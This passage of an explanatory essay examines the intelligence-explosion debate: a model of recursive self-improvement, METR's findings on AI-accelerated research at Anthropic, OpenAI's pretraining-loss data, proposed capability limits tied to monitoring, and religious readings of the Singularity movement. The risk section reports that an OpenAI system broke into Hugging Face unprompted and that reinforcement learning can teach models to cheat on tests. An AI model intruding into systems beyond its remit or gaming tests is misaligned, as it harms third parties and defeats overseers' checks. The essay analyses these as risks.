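Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that engineers will probably build AI by a method they can extend. If more computing power and better training get a machine to the human level, further improvements in both should take it past that level. For the third premise, he assumed that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. An AI+ could then build a better designer than itself, which could do the same.

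He allowed for several obstacles. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or each gain might be smaller than the last. The ability to design AI might improve without the other abilities people care about. War or a shortage of resources might interrupt the work. People might decide not to build such machines, or stop others from doing so. Altman is proposing an obstacle of this last kind, so he can consistently expect an intelligence explosion and ask for limits that would prevent one. His proposal is far narrower than Joy's relinquishment, since he wants AI research to continue up to the limit.

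Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. An intelligence explosion that took fifty years would fit his argument and leave plenty of time for laws and safety research. People who expect superintelligence by 2030 need a much stronger claim about how quickly one improvement leads to the next.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

That claim depends on how much AI software improves as research effort accumulates. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *C* the total research effort put into it so far, and suppose that *S* = *C*^*r*. Then *r* is the number of times the software level doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 0.5, total research effort has to double twice for the software level to double once.

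Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does it twice as fast. Research effort then builds up at the rate d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*r*. The time for each doubling of the software follows in three steps:

- To double *S*, total effort *C* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
- The effort still to be added is proportional to *C*, and AI adds it at a speed of *C*^*r*, so the time needed is proportional to *C*^(1−*r*).
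- Since *C* has grown by 2^(1/*r*) since the last doubling began, the next one takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long.

Each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before when *r* is 1.2, and about 1.35 times as long when *r* is 0.7. A low *r* makes the software improve more and more slowly, but it doesn't stop improving. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, by contrast, progress stops if each improvement leads to less than one more.

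If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about four and a half years. Infinite improvement is impossible, so the model must fail before then, but it may do so only after a very large improvement.

The model leaves out experiments. Researchers must test ideas by training AI systems, which takes computing power, and factories cannot make chips as quickly as companies can copy software. A common way to include this limit is to make research effort depend equally on labour and computing power, so that four times the labour with the same computing power gives only twice the effort. If computing power stays fixed, effort then builds up at the rate *C*^(*r*/2), and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

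| *r* | AI labour only: each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Labour and fixed computing power: each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years | 1.90 times as long | 345 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years | 1.41 times as long | 37 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years | 1.26 times as long | 17 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and all the figures assume that the first takes six months. With the same *r* of 1.2, ten doublings can take three years or seventeen, depending on how much experiments matter. The true time could also lie outside the table's range. If some experiments are indispensable, extra labour eventually adds nothing. But better software can run the same experiment with less computing power, and a better researcher can learn as much from fewer experiments.

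Some improvements also work well only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives an invented example in which a design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes one a hundred thousand times larger four times as efficient. A company with a fixed amount of computing power could never reach the scale at which such methods work well. Davidson agrees that this makes an explosion less likely, but guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and so hardly count gains that depend on greater scale.

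Nobody knows *r* well. In 2024 Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. Their most precise estimate, for the chess program Stockfish, was about 0.8, while some of the less certain ones were above 1. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden's best guess for AI was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top only 0.6 times as long. Even setting aside disagreements about computing power, these estimates do not settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

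### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the self-improvement loop has started comes from METR. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

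METR mainly relied on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

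That last guess matters most, because companies can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips, but it is the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the point that decides whether this is recursive self-improvement.

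Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the hidden evidence. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that:

- Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better methods. If the two contributed equally before, and only the methods sped up, they must now be improving about three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
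- Better methods need experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and computing power has not sped up, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. This brings her to roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. But in a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools are far better now, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

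Cotra says that simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year, but her own figures also give a reason for doubt. If ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress, the trend can continue only while AI multiplies labour fast enough to offset these diminishing returns.

Nostalgebraist suspects a simpler explanation of the acceleration, that Anthropic had the same one-off gain OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a similar amount. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, before AI agents could do much research.

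The published data cannot rule out this serious alternative. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It believes AI explains most of the faster pace today, but its reasons are among the parts Anthropic removed.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) considers what the findings mean for an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, the second slightly stronger and the third somewhat stronger. Progress at Anthropic sped up although the growth of its training computation did not, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's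 pace. Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but "could still go either way", and does not give a new estimate of *r*.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's November data measure only how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Engineers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they then take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

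OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

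METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the published figures for OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to the next step that Pachocki describes would take about five or six months. However, the steeper line is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers less than a year of releases.

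The older part of the curve may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were. This would make the early line too flat and exaggerate the later acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

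Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI struggled for about two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. Brockman described the model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If so, accumulated human research appeared on the graph all at once, and the curve should flatten when OpenAI has used it up. Figures for the next few models would help test this explanation. Plotting loss against computation used, as Raschka suggests, would also help by separating the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

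A sevenfold change in the loss trend also does not mean that AI became useful seven times as fast. Two broad indexes of ability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in a note of 5 December, METR tried to explain this mismatch with the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR's review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

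### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the better-known doubters. He argued that AI could not learn on the job as people do, and earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

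Patel does not think today's AI is close to replacing most workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, gives quick and clear feedback, so AI will become very good at it before it is good at most jobs. AI would then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be able to do the other jobs too.

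One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into something a machine can measure without cheating. Patel answered that researchers already have such measures, including pretraining loss and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. AI could plausibly take over that work.

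Wu's objection is still a serious one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and an AI that worked only to reduce the loss would have missed it. Patel's other measures might have detected it, but somebody would have had to choose and weight them.

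Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI, is more doubtful. He has long argued that better methods arrive alongside more computing power, so nobody can be sure how far research would get with only one of them. He also stresses that a great deal of practical knowledge, spread across the whole economy, lies outside the laboratory.

METR's findings make the strongest form of Erdil's argument less plausible, since Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power. Patel's argument depends on the acceleration reinforcing itself, which the findings do not show.

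### Evidence of speed and evidence of danger

These measurements all concern the speed of progress. A company could double that speed with models that people fully control, and a model that had stopped improving could still do terrible harm.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The threshold is met when AI is plausibly the reason that progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI began to help much. Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. Crossing the threshold is a reason to take more care, but it does not show that a model has goals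 its makers don't share.

An OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling it to, which would be worrying even if AI never improved again. The attack shows that a capable system can do serious things its makers did not intend, but it does not show that the system would resist correction afterwards.

Speed makes such failures more dangerous because it leaves less time to find and fix them. If a year's progress takes six months, safety researchers have half as long to test each new generation, unless AI speeds up their work as well. People also understand less of the research when AI does it. An engineer who cannot follow how one model trained the next will find it hard to tell whether the new one has the right goals.

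Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss and other measures, and go further only when its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, since it leaves out reinforcement learning.

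Companies held at a fixed loss would have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, such as teaching models to cheat on tests. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still became more capable about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a strict limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. That would give safety researchers more time, but it would not stop recursive self-improvement.

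The other half of the proposal is harder to put into practice. Companies can calculate a model's loss to several decimal places, but they have no comparable number for how well they understand the model or how likely their monitoring is to catch it misbehaving. Without such numbers, each company would have to judge for itself whether it had reached the milestone, while its competitors waited to see if it would go ahead.

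## Robert Geraci's comparison of the movement with apocalyptic religion

People believed in the Singularity for decades before there was any acceleration for METR or OpenAI to measure. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, tried to explain why by comparing popular books about robots with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. He concluded that the structure of the robot books came from the prophecies.

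### A heaven made of software

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) relies mainly on two books by Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He also includes several writers with similar ideas, among them Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who expects people to become cyborgs, and Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who is drawn to the idea of godlike machines and fears a war over them.

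Geraci takes his religious examples from texts such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. They describe a world controlled by evil, which God will soon defeat. In these texts, good people will then live for ever in a new kingdom. They will have glorified bodies, because sin has tainted their present ones. God has already planned all this, so nobody can prevent it.

Geraci finds a counterpart to each part of this story. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the world's main flaw is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The break comes with the Singularity, which both men expect soon and consider inevitable. People get new bodies by copying their minds into machines, and eventually they live in cyberspace without bodies. With enough computing power, they could even bring back the dead as simulations. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to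 the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the events also come in the same order. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God makes everything new. In the books about robots, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, and machine minds later leave biological life behind.

The movement does resemble apocalyptic religion, but Geraci found the resemblance partly by choosing the authors who show it best. Even Warwick wants to add computers to the brain rather than leave the body. In his last years, Good suspected that the machines would drive humanity extinct, with no heaven to follow, and Yudkowsky thinks nothing guarantees a happy ending. The comparison fits Kurzweil's school much better than Vinge's or Yudkowsky's.

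The movement's resemblance to apocalyptic religion does not prove that it borrowed from religion, since people everywhere dislike growing old and dying. Geraci's best evidence for borrowing is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, even manufactured objects can be sacred, and priests sometimes held ceremonies when the first robots arrived in Japanese factories. Geraci thinks such beliefs help explain why the Japanese welcome robots into everyday life without a story about escaping the body.

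Geraci compared only two cultures, and a later survey, run by Katja Grace in 2016, counts against a simple version of his explanation. AI researchers with first degrees from Asian universities expected machines to beat people at every task in about 30 years, while those with first degrees from North American universities expected it in about 74. Researchers evidently don't need to grow up in a Christian culture to expect superhuman machines soon, although Grace did not ask them about uploading or immortality.

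### What the stories do for the field

Geraci thinks these stories bring prestige to robotics and AI and give governments and donors a reason to fund them. A laboratory that might be building the next stage of evolution sounds far more important than one that makes better warehouse robots. Moravec did both kinds of work. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls that Moravec, while working for a start-up that designed warehouse robots, said in an email that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

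Some officials took the stories seriously. William Bainbridge, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, co-edited the proceedings of government-sponsored conferences on enhancing human abilities and helped found a group that wanted to make uploading possible. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on such research, but he cannot show that it did. President Clinton had already launched the national nanotechnology programme in 2000, and many scientists with no interest in immortality also wanted the funding.

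Engineers seem to have cared less. Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked for years, and many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. But he recruited some of the hobbyists through a robotics website, so they may not be typical, and those who had read such a book didn't necessarily believe it.

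In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of 385,000, published a special report on the Singularity. Most of the contributors thought the Singularity was distant or impossible. Geraci still counts the report as proof of the movement's growing influence, because the editors thought the subject worth discussing. By that standard even ridicule would count as proof, so it is hard to see what evidence could have shown that the influence was small.

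### Rescue, ruin and what people can do about it

James Hughes was more interested in the mistakes that such beliefs cause. Hughes is himself a prominent transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), he discusses millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one. Christian millennialists disagree about how much of the work is theirs:

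- Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until Christ returns, and generally think people cannot change when that happens.
- Postmillennialists think people have to build the kingdom of heaven on Earth first.
- Amillennialists think the kingdom has already begun, despite the evil that remains.

Hughes warns of four errors in modern versions of these beliefs. People may be too hopeful, too afraid, fatalistic (thinking nothing they do will matter) or "messianic" (convinced that one person or group has a unique part to play in saving the world). He thinks all four lead people to undervalue ordinary politics.

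The table sorts the movement's main figures by what outcome they expect and what they think will decide it. The entries for Good, Musk, Altman and the present-day Yudkowsky are based on their own statements, and Hughes discusses the others.

| Figure | Expected outcome | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Rescue | Trends that people can hardly alter |
| Diamandis | Rescue | New technology and the choices of leaders |
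| Moravec | Rescue for people who become machines, perhaps ruin for the rest | Competition |
| Vinge | Either | How it begins, since nobody can prevent it |
| Joy | Ruin, unless scientists hold back | Collective restraint |
| De Garis | Probably ruin | Machines that escape control |
| Good, late in life | Ruin | International competition |
| Yudkowsky in the 2000s | Either | The few people who design the first machine |
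| Yudkowsky now | Ruin, unless governments stop AI | An international halt |
| Musk | Probably rescue | Competition, which participants can try to steer |
| Altman, December 2026 | Rescue, if limits hold | Companies or governments |

Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, calls Yudkowsky's institute the "messianic" version of the movement, and its plan to build a friendly superintelligence "a form of magical thinking". The "messianic" label fitted the institute when it expected a handful of programmers to decide everyone's fate, but it fits less well now that the institute campaigns for a treaty, the kind of politics Hughes wanted. Altman's position has also changed. In July 2026 he sounded like an amillennialist when he said that the singularity had arrived, but by December he thought the outcome depended on limits that nobody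 had yet agreed on.

These categories are loose. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, treats the hopeful forecast as postmillennial because in it people create the golden age by gradual effort. But Hughes says most believers think technology advances whatever people do. Both descriptions fit parts of Kurzweil's work.

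Hughes also had a side in the quarrel. He says libertarians and Singularitarians pushed his own wing, the left, off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009. But he admits that a belief can fit one of his categories without being wrong. For example, great fear was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis.

Fear of catastrophe can even be useful. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s engineers worried that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and stop working. Some people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on better systems, and the date passed without major failures. According to Hughes, many analysts believe the preparations prevented serious problems, though people still argue about whether they needed to cost so much.

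### Horgan's change of mood

John Horgan once thought the movement was funny. In October 2008 he debated Kurzweil as the "token skeptic" at the Singularity Summit in San Jose. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reports a sell-out audience of 500. Kurzweil showed graphs of accelerating progress, and Horgan replied that scientists had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia and did not know how brains produce minds. The audience laughed when he said he had once become a godlike cosmic computer on a drug trip and had not enjoyed it.

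In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) explains why he was frightened by October 2025. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the world's richest men now believed in some version of the Singularity and had grown close to Donald Trump. Horgan argues that AI is already replacing workers, using vast amounts of energy and feeding an arms race, while the people selling it offer more AI as the solution.

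Horgan is right that a strange belief matters more when powerful people hold it, but he overstates his case when he says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. Drugs that help the immune system attack tumours have kept some people with advanced melanoma alive for many years. In 2024 American regulators approved the first schizophrenia drug in decades that works in a new way. Neither advance came from superintelligent machines, so they offer little support for Kurzweil's case, but they weaken Horgan's view that science has stalled.

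The word "cult" is also misleading. The movement had shared hopes and a revered leader, but it did not control what its members heard. Cults usually keep critics away from their members, while the Summit's organisers put one on stage against their star speaker. Hanson's *Singularity PR Dupes?* (2009) suggested, less generously, that the organisers were gaining credibility for their claims by inviting respected people who did not even address those claims. A reporter for The New Atlantis at that year's Summit thought the movement's aims were like those of a spiritual movement, though speakers mostly took these aims for granted.

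### Whether the beliefs serve AI companies

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, goes further than Geraci. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he argues that speculation about superintelligence is no basis for policy, because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and the emergence of superintelligence would be a unique event, with no earlier cases for calibrating a forecast. He adds that many of these stories would mean the same if "superintelligence" were replaced with "magic", "miracle" or "deity".

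Some sentences about superintelligence still make sense if "God" is substituted for it. Horgan quotes Altman as saying that once people have a really powerful superintelligence, addressing climate change "will not be particularly difficult", and a believer could say the same of God. But the substitution fails when a claim has measurable content. MIRI's draft treaty sets a numerical limit on training runs, and nobody could write such a rule for a deity. And if nobody can calibrate a forecast of disaster because there are no earlier cases, nobody can be sure that the danger is small either.

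Grba is more persuasive about business. Leading AI companies warn that AGI could be catastrophic, and often argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should have a licence to build it, a rule that would benefit those companies. He also points out that fear of extinction can make extreme remedies look reasonable. In 2019 Nick Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch for people about to do something catastrophic. Bostrom has said the name was ironic, but he presented the system as one possible way to prevent disaster.

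Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known argument of this kind. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, Singularitarianism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future when making decisions. They trace the wish for AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which aimed to breed better human beings, and argue that its prejudices survive. In their view, people building AGI harm marginalised groups, concentrate power and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to make tools for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures, instead of one system meant to know everything.

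The historical link between transhumanism and eugenics has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Hughes says almost all transhumanists today insist that people should decide for themselves about having children. Eugenicists developed much of modern statistics, including correlation, and researchers now use those methods to measure racial bias in AI.

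The charge about accountability does not depend on this history, and people can check it by comparing what companies say with what they do. Altman had warned for years that AI might end humanity, yet in August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required the makers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, saying that such rules should be federal. This supports Gebru and Torres, but OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish figures that helped its competitors is evidence against their charge.

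The physicist and writer Adam Becker criticizes even the people who want to stop AI. Religion News Service quotes him as saying that those who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who promise salvation. His claim has some support. The 2010 Singularity Summit helped DeepMind get started, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly out of fear of what others might build. But these effects don't show that the people warning about AI meant to help the companies, and the treaty MIRI wants would badly hurt them.

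### What a resemblance can settle

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter in 1965, when they reported detecting faint radiation left over from the early universe. Geraci doesn't claim that the Singularity is false, and says the movement's promises matter "whether or not they are plausible".

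The resemblance can still be a reason to give a person's confidence less weight. If people believe in the Singularity because it comforts them, their belief is poor evidence that it will happen. But their arguments still need an answer, because hoping for heaven or fearing extinction doesn't change the strength of an argument such as Good's about machines that design better machines.

Kevin Kelly noticed that people tend to predict that escape from death will come just in time to save them, and Hughes cites this as a sign of bias. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast.

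Wishful thinking also cannot explain why some people, including Yudkowsky and, in later life, Good, have predicted their own deaths. Sceptics have motives too, since it is comforting to think that nothing terrible will happen, and researchers who study AI's present harms compete for attention and grants with those who study extinction.

### Confidence, recruitment and present harms

The comparison is most useful for explaining how believers behave. One way to test this is to see what they do when a predicted date passes. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844. When he did not, some decided that the prophecy had come true in heaven, and their successors founded a church that still flourishes. Kurzweil's claim to be on schedule, after he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power, looks a little like this. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland,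 however, openly moved their forecasts for AGI later and then earlier again. A fairer test would be to ask believers and sceptics in advance what would change their minds, and then see whether it does.

Recruitment is harder to explain. After the 2008 Summit, a blogger wrote in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that leaving the subject out of a long-term business plan would soon look incompetent. This sounds like a conversion, but the post doesn't show what caused it. Hughes found in 2007 that about two-thirds of the World Transhumanist Association's members were atheists, agnostics or other nonbelievers. Perhaps the movement gives them hopes that other people find in religion, as Geraci's account would suggest. But technical people may simply be less religious and like technology more. To test these explanations, researchers could compare members with equally technical people outside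 the movement, and ask both groups how much they fear death.

Critics also say that dramatic future dangers distract people from present ones. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* complained in 2020 that Stuart Russell's 300-page book about controlling AI spent only a handful of pages on biased algorithms. Hughes compares this to public health after the September 2001 attacks, when the American government concentrated more on bioterrorism than on natural epidemics, which were likelier and deadlier.

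Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on the public in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. This is good evidence that the public can keep both dangers in mind, but weak evidence about donors and legislators, who have limited money and time. To find out whether they neglect present harms, someone would have to compare how they used their money and time before and after they became worried about extinction.
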